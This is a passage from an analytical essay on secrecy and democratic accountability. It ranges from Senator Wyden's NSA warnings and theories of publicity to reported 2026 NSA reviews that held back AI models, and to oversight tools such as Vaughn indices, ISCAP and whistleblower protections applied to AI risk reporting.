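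Most legislators would be in the same position if they were briefed on a cryptographic weakness. At a minimum, they would need an adviser who understood the mathematics, had the same access and did not work for the agency giving the briefing.

### What Ron Wyden could not say

As a member of the intelligence committee, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon read and understood the evidence that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, including whom they called, when and for how long. He objected to the collection. The government relied on a section of the Patriot Act that let it demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had accepted that practically everyone's records were relevant, because analysts might later need to search them for a suspect's contacts.

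Nobody could learn this by reading the law. On 26 May 2011, as the Senate prepared to extend that section, Wyden warned that when Americans discovered how the government had secretly interpreted it, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He did not say what the interpretation was. The Senate approved the extension the same day by 72 votes to 23.

The warning did turn a deep secret into a shallow one, because journalists now knew that a secret interpretation existed. The *New York Times* sued for a government report about it, but in 2012 a judge let the government keep the report secret. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall kept writing public letters about the gap between what people thought the law allowed and what officials claimed it allowed, but readers could not tell from the letters whether the interpretation concerned a technicality or allowed a database of the nation's phone calls.

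At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Wyden's office had sent the question the day before. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not explain why in public. Three months later, newspapers published a court order that Edward Snowden had leaked, which demanded phone records. Clapper apologised for his answer, which he called clearly erroneous.

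Change came fairly quickly after that. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress replaced it with a system in which phone companies kept the records. Secrecy was only part of the reason this had not happened earlier, because most of Wyden's colleagues on the committee knew about the programme and supported it. But secrecy kept Wyden from taking the disagreement to other legislators' voters or to independent lawyers, who might have judged it differently.

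### What a legislator may lawfully disclose

Wyden could have revealed the programme in a Senate speech without going to prison. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for "any Speech or Debate in either House". In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that this protection covered Gravel and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not Gravel's arrangement to have a private company publish the papers. A senator who gives a secret to a reporter therefore has no such immunity.

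Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate can still censure or expel a senator whose speech discloses the intelligence committee's classified information without authorisation, or remove them from the committee. The senator would probably lose access to further classified information, and agencies might brief the whole committee less fully.

The same resolution provides a lawful way to disclose classified information. The committee can vote to publish it if it decides that publication would serve the public interest. If the president objects in writing, the committee can ask the full Senate to decide. A worried senator therefore has to persuade a majority of the committee. Supporters of the rule reasonably argue that no legislator should be able to decide alone to expose an agent or a military operation. But the rule also lets a majority that is comfortable with a programme keep both the programme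 and the minority's objections secret.

Wyden's remaining options were to ask the executive to declassify the information, question officials in public, or hint. A legislator who learned from a classified briefing that the encryption weaknesses were worse than the public statements implied would have the same options. A hint would be particularly risky in that case, because a few vague words from an informed senator could set off another fall in the markets without telling system owners what to replace.

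### Clearances as a means of control

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because access to classified information comes with holding office. Their staff need clearances, which the executive branch grants. The executive also decides much of what legislators hear, and the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. An administration can't disqualify a senator for being difficult, but it can keep the senator from bringing a qualified adviser to a briefing.

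For everyone else, the executive's control is stronger. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outside bodies should generally not second-guess a decision to refuse one. There is a sound reason for this, since an agency may have to act on a suspicion it can't prove in court, but the same discretion makes it easy to punish a critic.

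The physicist Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, after opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The official reasons were his character and past associations. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Secretary of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been flawed. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to withdraw access to classified information from named political opponents and from Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented whistleblowers. That December a federal judge blocked the order as it applied to Zaid, so courts can still review some clearance decisions despite *Egan*. By then Zaid had spent months without the access he needed to represent some clients.

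A clearance can also limit what a person publishes for the rest of their life. People who receive the most sensitive intelligence usually must promise to submit related writing for official review before publishing it. Former CIA officer Frank Snepp broke such a promise when he published a book about the fall of Saigon. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his profits from the book, even though the government had not claimed that it contained classified information.

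An academic cryptographer who accepts a clearance to check one AI finding might face years of arguments over which of their later ideas came from the secret file. Under the rule the NSA is considering, a researcher at an AI company would risk more than an outside adviser, who can normally go back to their own work after losing a clearance. The company researcher would need the clearance to do their regular work.

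## Can decisions based on restricted evidence be democratically legitimate?

Even if a government briefed all the right experts, legislators and companies, nearly everyone affected by its decision would have to accept it without seeing the evidence. A decision is democratically legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to treat it as made on their behalf, even if they disagree with it. People who lose a vote usually have good reason to treat the result this way, but it is less clear that people do when they can't examine the grounds for a decision.

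### Kant's publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for policies that affect other people's rights. Officials should imagine announcing the principle behind the policy. If the announcement would defeat the policy, the policy is unjust. For example, a large state could not announce that it was entitled to absorb any small neighbour in its way, because the small states would unite against it.

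The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant's publicity test is hypothetical. Officials must be able to announce the principle behind a policy but don't have to, so the test allows actual secrecy. Passing it doesn't prove that a policy is just. Kant thought, for example, that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten to execute rebels, since nobody could stop him.

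It is hard to decide how precisely to state the principle. If the police announced that they would raid a mafia hideout on Tuesday, the raid would fail, but that doesn't make it unjust. The police could easily publish the more general principle that they may keep the dates of raids secret. But an official who states a principle vaguely enough can make almost any policy pass the test. The philosopher David Luban suggested that a policy's failure once announced counts against it only if it would fail at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. Failure would therefore count against a plan to conquer small states, which have a good reason to resist, but not against the raid, because gangsters have no good reason to flee.

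On this reading, a government may withhold a method of breaking encryption because thieves would use it, but voters' reasonable objections would not justify hiding a decision.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 that an action can be right if done secretly even though it would be wrong if done openly. He added that people should keep this doctrine itself fairly secret. Some exceptions to a moral rule do good only while they are rare, and if everyone heard that lying was sometimes fine, people would lie more. An official could similarly argue that one quiet refusal to let a company release an AI model does good, but that a widely known practice of refusals would make every developer less candid. The argument is coherent, but nobody could correct the official, because nobody else would know there was a judgment to examine.

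### Reasons that citizens can assess

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue for a stricter standard, under which officials owe citizens reasons that citizens could accept and the information needed to assess them. They say actual people must have the chance to object, so the approval of an ideal public isn't enough. "This model is dangerous" is a reason, but nobody can assess it without knowing roughly how dangerous the model is and how officials found out.

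The legal scholar Pozen (2010) writes in *Deep Secrecy* that Gutmann and Thompson would still let officials keep "particular secrets", such as the identity of a source, but not "general secrets" about larger plans and goals.

*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) addresses a problem that this standard leaves open. Citizens need information to hold officials to account, but some policies that citizens want would fail if they were public. Officials can't ask for approval of a particular secret without revealing it. Thompson's solution was second-order publicity, in which officials keep the matter secret but the public openly debates and decides the rule that permits the secrecy. For example, voters can decide whether the police may use unmarked cars, and for which offences, without learning which cars are unmarked.

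Pozen describes this kind of consent in three stages. The public first chooses a rule on secrecy, officials then act under it, and the public later learns enough to evaluate what they did. For instance, a legislature might let officials withhold the test results of a dangerous AI model for two years, provided they then publish them. If officials never publish the results, the consent becomes less meaningful every year, because the people who gave it can't find out what they agreed to.

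Officials often justify secrecy by saying that it is necessary. Mokrosinska, in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, argues that necessity does not make executive secrecy legitimate. This seems right, since officials can need a power that no one has given them.

Another possible defence is that people already accept many laws because of who made them and how, even when they think the laws unwise. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* considers secret government power in light of this feature of authority. If people can accept a law without agreeing with the reasons for it, perhaps they can also accept a decision without seeing the reasons. But someone who obeys a law they dislike at least knows that the law exists and whom to vote against.

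### Deep and shallow secrets

A public rule on secrecy gives little protection against secrets that nobody expects. During the Second World War, the US government carried out radiation experiments on people. Americans knew that the military had wartime secrets, but they had no reason to suspect this one. Gutmann and Thompson therefore call the experiments a deep secret, as opposed to a shallow secret, which people know officials are keeping.

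Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know the secret exists, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. Suppose the CIA secretly plans to assassinate a foreign leader. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome more than telling a hundred extra CIA officers, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they might try to stop the plan.

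Pozen finds it hard to see any democratic justification for deep secrets. An official who keeps a shallow secret in good faith can argue that the public would probably have approved, but one who keeps a deep secret has little basis for this claim, since testing it would mean telling more people. Pozen also argues that a people can delegate power to act in secret within known limits, but that they abandon self-rule if they authorise policies that others can never discover or influence.

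Courts and freedom-of-information laws don't help much with deep secrets, because people have to suspect that a record exists before they can sue for it or request it.

### Guardians and their overseers

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had in effect handed nuclear strategy to a small group who resembled the guardians, the wise rulers of Plato's *Republic*. Dahl took the case for guardians seriously, because nuclear strategy was highly technical and a mistake could kill millions. But he argued that good guardians would need to know what is worth risking as well as how the weapons work. A physicist can estimate how many people a strike would kill but has no special authority on whether a country should threaten one.

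Dahl also doubted that the strategists' technical knowledge was as reliable as it seemed. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so predictions about one depended heavily on assumptions about how leaders would behave. AI testers have better evidence because they can watch a model attack a practice network, but they still have no special ability to weigh a safer network against a delay in medical research.

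A common response is to let legislators or judges see the secrets and supervise the experts. In *Secrets and Leviathan* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that this only shifts the problem to the overseers. They may expose what they are supposed to protect if they work openly, but if they work in secret, citizens can't tell whether they are doing the job well. For example, if a committee reported every year that it "reviewed the programme and found it lawful", voters couldn't tell from the report whether it had studied every file or only attended one briefing.

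Sagar concludes that unauthorised leaks are often the most effective check in practice. But leakers and the journalists who publish their information are also hard to hold to account. They decide for themselves what the public should know, and they may have partisan motives.

Sagar's argument applies less strongly when overseers disagree in public. When Ron Wyden warned about the secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, voters learned that at least one informed senator was alarmed. But they could not tell whether Wyden or the committee's majority was right, which is the difficulty Sagar describes.

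### What deliberation loses

Suppose a government announces that it has delayed an AI model for a year because of "an unacceptable cybersecurity risk", and says nothing more. The public can still argue about the decision but loses four useful abilities.

When the evidence is restricted, people can't contest the size of the risk. In an open debate, critics might point out that the testers used practice networks with no defenders, so real attacks would succeed less often. Supporters might answer that real attackers would have more time. Without these details, the argument is mostly about whether to trust the officials, and many people will decide that based on which party is in power.

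Outsiders also find it harder to propose alternatives. A group of hospitals might suggest releasing the model to defenders first, and a cloud company might offer to monitor the accounts that use it. Neither can tell whether its idea would deal with the danger that worried officials. The government is left with the options its own staff thought of.

Restricting the evidence also makes it difficult for voters to assign blame. Suppose officials release the next model and criminals use it to shut down a port. An official who had ignored a 30% chance of this would deserve much more blame than one who had accepted a chance of one in ten thousand, but voters couldn't tell the two apart. For the same reason, they can't give proper credit to officials who make a difficult decision well.

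Restricting evidence makes it harder for outsiders to point out issues that officials overlooked, and this loss is the hardest to detect. Officials might spend months on whether a model could attack power stations and never consider that small software companies need it to find flaws in their own products. An outsider who saw a list of the issues discussed could quickly ask why this one was missing. If the public summary gives only the conclusion, outsiders can't see the omission, and the officials don't know they made it.

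If the decision is secret as well as the evidence, there is no public argument at all.

### Can citizens set the goals while experts choose the means?

The best defence of decisions based on restricted evidence is that citizens can decide how much danger to accept in return for the benefits of AI, while experts who see the full evidence work out how to respect that choice. Much of government already works this way. Voters can demand clean drinking water without reading toxicology reports, and they lose little by letting engineers choose the filters.

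The defence works well when the hidden detail concerns only the method, but it is much weaker when that detail determines how large the risk is, because citizens then can't tell which policy serves their goals.

Suppose that holding back a model for six months would cost $2 billion, because defenders could not use it to find and repair flaws. Releasing it would create a probability *p* of an additional attack causing $50 billion in damage. A citizen who gives both kinds of loss equal weight should support release if:

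> *p* × 50 < 2, or *p* < 4%

A more cautious citizen, who counts damage from an attack double, should support release only if *p* is below 2%.

| Secret estimate of *p* | Equal weight | Attack damage counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | Release |
| 3% | Release | Hold back |
| 10% | Hold back | Hold back |

A public summary that describes "a serious risk" could fit any of these rows. Both citizens know exactly what they want, but they can't tell from the summary which decision to support or whether they disagree with each other. They would agree at 1% or 10%, but at 3% they would have a political dispute that experts have no authority to settle.

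Citizens could keep control of decisions based on secret evidence by drawing the line in advance, but only if the line is public and the evidence gives a reasonably firm estimate. For example, a legislature could order officials to hold back any model with a risk above 4%, and officials could apply this rule to secret evidence. This fits Thompson's idea of second-order publicity. But if the experts think the risk is somewhere between 1% and 10%, somebody must decide whether to act on the low end, the middle or the high end. That is a decision about how cautious to be, so it belongs with the goals, and experts who make it in private are making policy, perhaps without realising it.

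People also change their goals when they learn more. A voter might accept a 4% chance of large financial losses, but not if hospitals were the most likely targets.

Officials can answer many of these objections by publishing the rough size of the risk, who would suffer and how uncertain the estimate is, while withholding the method of attack. Readers would still have to trust the figures, but they could use them to judge whether a policy serves their goals.

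### The models the government held back

On 6 December 2026 VandeHei reported that the NSA examined unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slowed them down. The administration had also rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei did not name the models or say when this happened, and found it "not entirely clear" why officials kept it quiet. Officials hid the decisions themselves in the model reviews, whereas when they warned about weak encryption that week, they told the public what to do but hid most of the evidence.

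The public had reason to expect something much milder. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The section on these reviews states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

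The length of the review had already been a political issue. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft in May, saying he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. The White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the change to 30 days because labs could take part without delaying their releases. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president then publicly favoured working with AI companies over regulating them. Anyone following the debate would have concluded that the opponents of government delays had won.

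Everyone may have stayed within the order. A developer might have agreed to hold back a model after officials showed it a worrying test result, and a voluntary agreement is not a licence. But a company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA. It is unclear from VandeHei's short account how much choice the developers had.

The testing was a fairly shallow secret. People knew from the June order that the government would use a classified benchmark to measure models' hacking abilities. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA had a key role in the programme, although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The rejections were a much deeper secret. As with the wartime radiation experiments, people knew about the general activity but had no notice of this part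 of it. In this case, the published order also suggested that there would be no rejections.

Critics had warned of some of the danger in June. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that although a company can decline to hand over its model, it can't refuse the label, which depends on "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government might be able to widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

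The classified benchmark is also a problem for the division between goals and means. Officials set the threshold for a covered model as part of the classified process, so citizens can't debate where it should be. Citizens also don't know whether officials used the same threshold when they rejected models.

Whether the reviews pass Kant's test depends on what officials did. They could easily announce that they may privately ask a developer to delay a dangerous model, but they could not comfortably announce that they may block a model while telling the public that no approval is required. People would have good reason to object to that.

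By Thompson's standard, the government handled test results better than rejections. It publicly announced that the benchmark would be classified and that access would come with nondisclosure rules, though by presidential order and without a vote in Congress. But the June order does not explain when officials may reject a model or for how long, and the testing framework that followed in August was not published.

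Pozen briefly suggests five circumstances that make it less objectionable to hide the existence of a policy. The reviews fit some of them better than others:

| Circumstance | How well the model reviews fit |
|---|---|
| Officials have clear legal authority | Poorly, if developers had no real choice; the June order authorises no mandatory approval |
| There is a crisis | Perhaps for the encryption findings, but less obviously for regular reviews |
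| The aims are narrow and uncontroversial | Partly; few people want to help hackers, but delaying American models was controversial |
| Disclosure could do severe harm | Well for test details, poorly for the fact that officials sometimes refuse |
| Officials acknowledge what they did as fully and quickly as possible | Poorly so far; the news came from a journalist |

Dahl's objection also applies. The NSA may be the best judge of whether a model can break into a power company. But keeping the model off the market also affects medical research, competition with China and the defenders who wanted to use it, and the NSA has no special expertise in weighing these against one another. Even if officials told the congressional intelligence committees about the rejections, Sagar's problem would remain, because voters could not learn whether the committees had approved. If any of the rejections came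 before the midterm elections in November, Americans chose a new Congress without knowing about them.

### The case for discretion

Officials still have serious reasons to handle such reviews quietly. If the government announced that it had refused a model, foreign spies would know which company to steal from. The announcement could also give the developer free publicity. A company that expected a public rejection might stay out of the voluntary scheme, and officials would then know less about the most powerful models.

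A private conversation can also stop a bad release the same afternoon, while legislators can take years to write a licensing system and developers release new models every few months. If a model would have helped criminals attack hospitals, patients benefit from the delay whether or not they can evaluate the reasons for it. It would be hard to defend a theory of democracy that required officials to let the release go ahead while they drafted a procedure.

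Discretion also has some support in democratic theory. Colaresi (2014) notes in *Not So Exceptional* that Kant and Bentham, who both argued for publicity, accepted exceptions for national security. Voters also elect the president, who is responsible for the NSA.

Secret decisions can also be carefully reasoned. Deeks (2020) argues that requiring officials to give reasons in secret brings some of the benefits of public reason-giving. The readers of these reasons include the people who carry out the decision, future administrations, foreign allies and an imagined public that might one day see the text. Having to write down why a model should not be released will probably make an NSA official think harder than only having to make a phone call. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the NSA's reviewers write such reasons, and Deeks accepts that secret reason-giving is not mainly a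 means of outside review.

Together, these arguments make a good case for hiding test results and, at least for a time, the names of rejected models. They do much less to justify hiding the fact that officials can reject a model. Under freedom-of-information laws, an agency sometimes refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is compatible with Kant's test if the public can debate the permitted grounds and there are procedural checks. Likewise, the NSA could refuse to discuss any particular model, while the government could openly state that a review can end in rejection, and on what grounds, without helping a spy choose a target.

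After such a statement, companies might lobby against the practice or challenge it in court, and members of Congress might ask who had authorised it. But on Luban's reading of Kant, reasonable opposition of this kind is a reason to doubt a policy rather than to hide it. The statement might also deter some developers from taking part in the voluntary scheme, although the companies whose models the administration turned down presumably know about the practice already.

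## What can hold the restricted tier to account?

Even if the government announced the grounds on which it may reject an AI model, citizens would still need someone to check that officials followed them. Courts, legislatures and agencies have developed several ways to oversee people who hold secrets. Most of these deal with government files, so some are much less effective when the secret belongs to a company.

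### A public list of what is missing

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's documents and sue if it refuses. The person suing must then argue about a text only the agency has read. In the early 1970s the Civil Service Commission refused to give the law professor Robert Vaughn its reports on how agencies managed their staff, claiming in general terms that they were exempt. Since the appeals court ruling in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (D.C. Circuit, 1973), agencies in such cases have had to produce an itemised list, called a Vaughn index, that ties each withheld passage to a specific exemption and justifies using it.

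According to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*, a judge should be able to decide from the index without reading the documents. The judge can read them in private instead, but LLRX's *FOIA Facts* (2003) points out that requesters then can't challenge the redactions, because they never hear the agency's reasons.

The index works badly when an agency fills it with stock phrases. In a case that a church brought against the FBI, the D.C. Circuit agreed that the bureau had not explained its withholdings in enough detail. In *Cynthia King, Appellant, v. United States Department of Justice* (1987), fourteen years after the Vaughn ruling, the same court ruled for a requester who made much the same complaint about the FBI. An agency also doesn't have to produce an index until somebody sues, so the index is little help with deep secrets.

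### A panel that can overrule an agency

Someone who wants a particular classified document can also ask the agency to review it for release. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995. Its members are senior officials from several departments who decide by majority vote. The agency that classified a document therefore can't block its release alone, though the agency's head can appeal to the president.

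The panel often disagrees with the agencies. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports that between 1996 and 2015 it reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more of the text in over 1,800 of them. The results vary a lot from year to year, as figures from the National Archives' *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003), Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) and a presentation by ISCAP (2019) show:

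| Year | Released in full | Released in part | Agency fully upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 11% | 55% | 34% |
| 2017 (financial year) | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 2018 (financial year) | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| 2019 (financial year) | 25% | 28% | 47% |

The figures suggest that officials from other departments, who have the same clearances and also care about security, often think the owner of a secret has withheld too much. They don't show that agencies overprotect three-quarters of their secrets, because requesters pick documents they think they can get released, many of them decades old, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals.

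The panel's main weakness is its speed. In the 2019 financial year it received 60 appeals and decided 24, which left 1,286 waiting. At that pace it would need more than fifty years to clear the backlog, even with no new appeals. Unredacted also expresses doubt that the panel's example has had much effect on how some agencies initially classify documents.

### Advocates who cannot consult their clients

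The special advocates in the British terrorism cases read secret evidence on a suspect's behalf. Since 2013 they have also worked in ordinary civil claims against the government, such as a claim that an intelligence agency took part in someone's mistreatment. Before then, ministers could keep secret evidence out of such a case, but neither side nor the judge could then use it.

In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, sets out the government's reasons for the change. Ministers said they had to settle claims that they might have defeated with the secret evidence. They also accepted that the old rule could hide "disgraceful behaviour" from a claimant's representatives. Under the new procedure, a judge considers the evidence and hears a special advocate's objections, but the advocate still can't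 ask the claimant whether the evidence is true.

The advocates also find it hard to tell the public how the system works. In 2021, 33 of them wrote a joint submission to Ouseley's review. They asked on 8 June for clearance to publish it and got it on 24 June, six days before the deadline for evidence, according to an account by one of the 33 in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). They had also met objections to joining wider public discussion, although they and the judges were the only people outside government who had seen the procedure from the inside. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) adds that the government's own submission was still unpublished that December.

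A review is evidently easy to put off when the law sets no fixed date for it. Parliament had ordered this review to take place as soon as reasonably practicable after June 2018, but ministers did not announce it until February 2021, and the report came out in November 2022. A year later they had still not responded, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023). The UK government eventually defended the procedure as a proper balance between open justice and national security.

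### Inspectors general and the CIA detention study

An inspector general investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general reviewed the agency's secret detention programme, and senior officials admitted in interviews that they knew little or nothing about what happened at one prison. But Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Senate ten years later that the CIA had withheld information from the inspector general during the review, or had given him false information (*Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Congressional Record, 2014).

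Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued.

Feinstein was presenting the results of a much larger inquiry by the Senate Intelligence Committee, which she chaired. It grew out of the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. The CIA's director told the committee in 2007 that he would have provided the tapes if it had asked for them, but the committee had not known they existed. Few inquiries have compared an agency's summaries with its files as thoroughly as this one did. The committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records. They checked 20 cases the agency had cited as successes for its harsh interrogation methods, and found that none held up. They also found that the CIA had given inaccurate accounts of the programme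 to the White House, the Justice Department, Congress and the public.

The CIA had considerable control over the inquiry. In the foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), Feinstein says the agency insisted that the committee's staff work in a building leased by the CIA. CIA employees later searched the committee's computer files there. The agency's inspector general concluded in 2014 that five employees had acted improperly, but a CIA review board recommended no punishment.

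The committee approved its study in December 2012, and the CIA sent its comments four months after the February deadline. In April 2014 the committee voted to publish a 500-page summary, which the executive branch had to declassify first. On 1 August officials returned it with 15% of the text blacked out. Feinstein said readers could not follow what remained or see the support for its conclusions. After four more months and over 400 requests from the committee, the redactions fell to less than 7%.

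The White House maintained that it had acted in good faith and had to protect national security, including the safety of people working overseas. Some redactions were easy to accept because the committee replaced secret names with invented ones. Readers could follow two contractors' actions through the summary without learning who they were.

The full study runs to 6,700 pages and is still classified. Feinstein chose not to seek its release with the summary, to avoid delay. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the study, the CIA official Higgins pointed out in *SSCI FOIA Higgins Decl* that the committee had sent only the summary for declassification. The courts ruled that the study belonged to Congress, which the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover. The Intercept's *One Year After the Senate Torture Report, No One's Read It* (2015) warned that the full study might be destroyed.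 Six of the fifteen committee members had voted against the study, and the CIA disputed parts of it. Outsiders who want to settle those disagreements still lack most of the evidence.

### The Russia report

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee, nine parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, finished a report on Russian interference in March 2019. By 17 October it had agreed the redactions with the agencies and sent the report to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, for confirmation. By convention, prime ministers try to reply within ten days. Dominic Grieve, who chaired the committee, complained in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee Report on Russia* (2019) that the lack of any explanation for the delay was unprecedented. The government replied that the delay was "not unusual", according to the Hansard Society's *Where is the Intelligence and Security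 Committee*.

Parliament dissolved on 6 November, and the committee dissolved with it. A new committee, formed after the December election, published the report on 21 July 2020. LSE's *The delayed publication of the Russia Report demonstrates why reform is needed* explains that a prime minister can't cut a passage for being politically embarrassing but can control when the report is published. The delay kept voters from seeing the report before the election, including its criticism that the government had not sought evidence of interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU.

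The Intelligence and Security Committee gained more power over one set of papers in 2026. In February the House of Commons demanded the documents on Lord Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington and asked the committee to rule on redactions for national security or international relations. The committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of 26 February records that officials first disputed who would make the final decision, but then confirmed in writing that nobody in government could overrule the committee's decision to publish. The first ruling went in the government's favour, according to its *Press Notice* (2026) of 11 March.

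By mid-May the committee had ruled on 337 documents. But the government was also redacting material on grounds the Commons had not approved, and it had withheld a security vetting file entirely. Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog* quotes the committee's complaint that ministers were making these other redactions "far too broadly". In the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), the minister Darren Jones argued that nobody would be frank in a vetting interview if politicians could later read the answers. Sir Jeremy Wright, the committee's deputy chair, had considerable sympathy with this argument but said the government had to ask the Commons to change its terms. His position seems right, because the government was otherwise deciding for itself what material the committee could review.

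The committee also has limited practical independence. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), the Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees, controls the committee's staff and money.

### Employees who raise the alarm

A whistleblower can reveal a deep secret that no committee knows to ask about. In 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The acting intelligence director held the complaint back, but the inspector general told Congress it existed, and the public could read it within weeks. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

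Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies is patchy. California protects some safety staff who warn the authorities, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. US trade-secret law lets employees give a company's secrets to an official or a lawyer in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may not be able to name a law the company has broken.

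The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill, would protect employees who report security vulnerabilities as well as violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. The bill's sponsor, Chuck Grassley, says in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' nondisclosure agreements deter current and former staff from speaking.

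Even a strong whistleblower law mostly compensates employees after a company has punished them, and many would rather keep their careers. Their warnings can also end up in another restricted tier, as employees' reports to California's attorney general do.

### Which devices would work for AI?

The Vaughn index would be the easiest to adopt. Citizens could argue about the reasons for secrecy without seeing the secret, as second-order publicity requires. For the encryption weaknesses of 2026, an index might have looked like this, with reasons invented for illustration:

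| Withheld | Possible reason | Strength of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Method of attack | Criminals could copy it | Strong until most systems have changed |
| Names of the algorithms | Attackers would know where to look | Debatable, since system owners need them too |
| Approximate computing cost | Rivals would learn how much there is to find | Weaker, since a broad category would reveal little |
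| Dates of discovery | Rivals could judge how far ahead the labs are | Weak after several months |

The authors could cite "public safety" for all four rows, but an index would require them to justify each one. California and New York already require companies to justify redactions where they can, and New York's AI office could use its rule-making power to set a standard form. The form should also cover evidence that never entered the report, since some omissions that mattered to METR were not marked as redactions. A developer could list every major test and incident in the period, then mark which ones it left out of the report.

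ISCAP could already hear an appeal over the NSA's classified documents on encryption, though its decision might come after everyone had upgraded their encryption. It also hears challenges from people who have access to a document and think its classification is wrong, so a cleared cryptographer could object without leaking anything. The panel has no authority over a company's own files, and a state panel that did would face problems under property law. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government may owe compensation if it publishes a trade secret after promising confidentiality. A state panel could avoid most of this problem by ordering the company to better describe what it left out, instead of publishing the secret.

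Europe is the most promising place for a special advocate, because the AI Office already receives the full model report. The office could appoint an expert to argue for a fuller public summary, and the expert could collect questions from hospitals or biologists before reading the report. In the United States, state officials usually hold only the company's summary, so an advocate would have little to read. METR has done similar work for Anthropic, but no higher authority could order Anthropic to publish more.

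The NSA's inspector general could investigate whether the agency already knew about the encryption weaknesses and publish the answer without revealing the mathematics. AI companies have no equivalent. The auditors they have agreed to hire may find just as much, but a company can usually choose its auditor and keep the findings confidential unless a contract or law provides otherwise.

Whistleblower protection is the accountability measure that adapts best to company secrets, because it doesn't depend on the company's consent. It is less useful once the government has classified a company's finding, because an employee who tells a journalist may then be prosecuted.

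Outside reviewers of AI companies could also avoid a delay like the Russia report's. Their contracts could let them publish a review after 30 days, leaving out only the particular passages that the company has asked to remove, with a reason for each. The company could then delay those passages, but it could not hold back the whole review by failing to reply.

### A checklist for readers

A reader can ask five questions about any public summary:

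1. **Is the withholding admitted?** The author should say that a fuller version exists and whether the summary omits whole topics.
2. **Is it explained?** The reason should fit the particular material. "Security" may justify hiding a method but not a sample size.
3. **Is it itemised?** Readers should be able to count the omissions and see what kind of information each one contains.
4. **Is it open to appeal?** Somebody independent of the author should be able to read the full text and order a change. A hash published with the summary would let them confirm that they had the original.
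5. **Is it due for review?** There should be a date on which the author must publish the material or justify the secrecy again.

Three cases give quite different answers:

| Question | Classified US document | Risk report redacted under California law | The labs' encryption statement of 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
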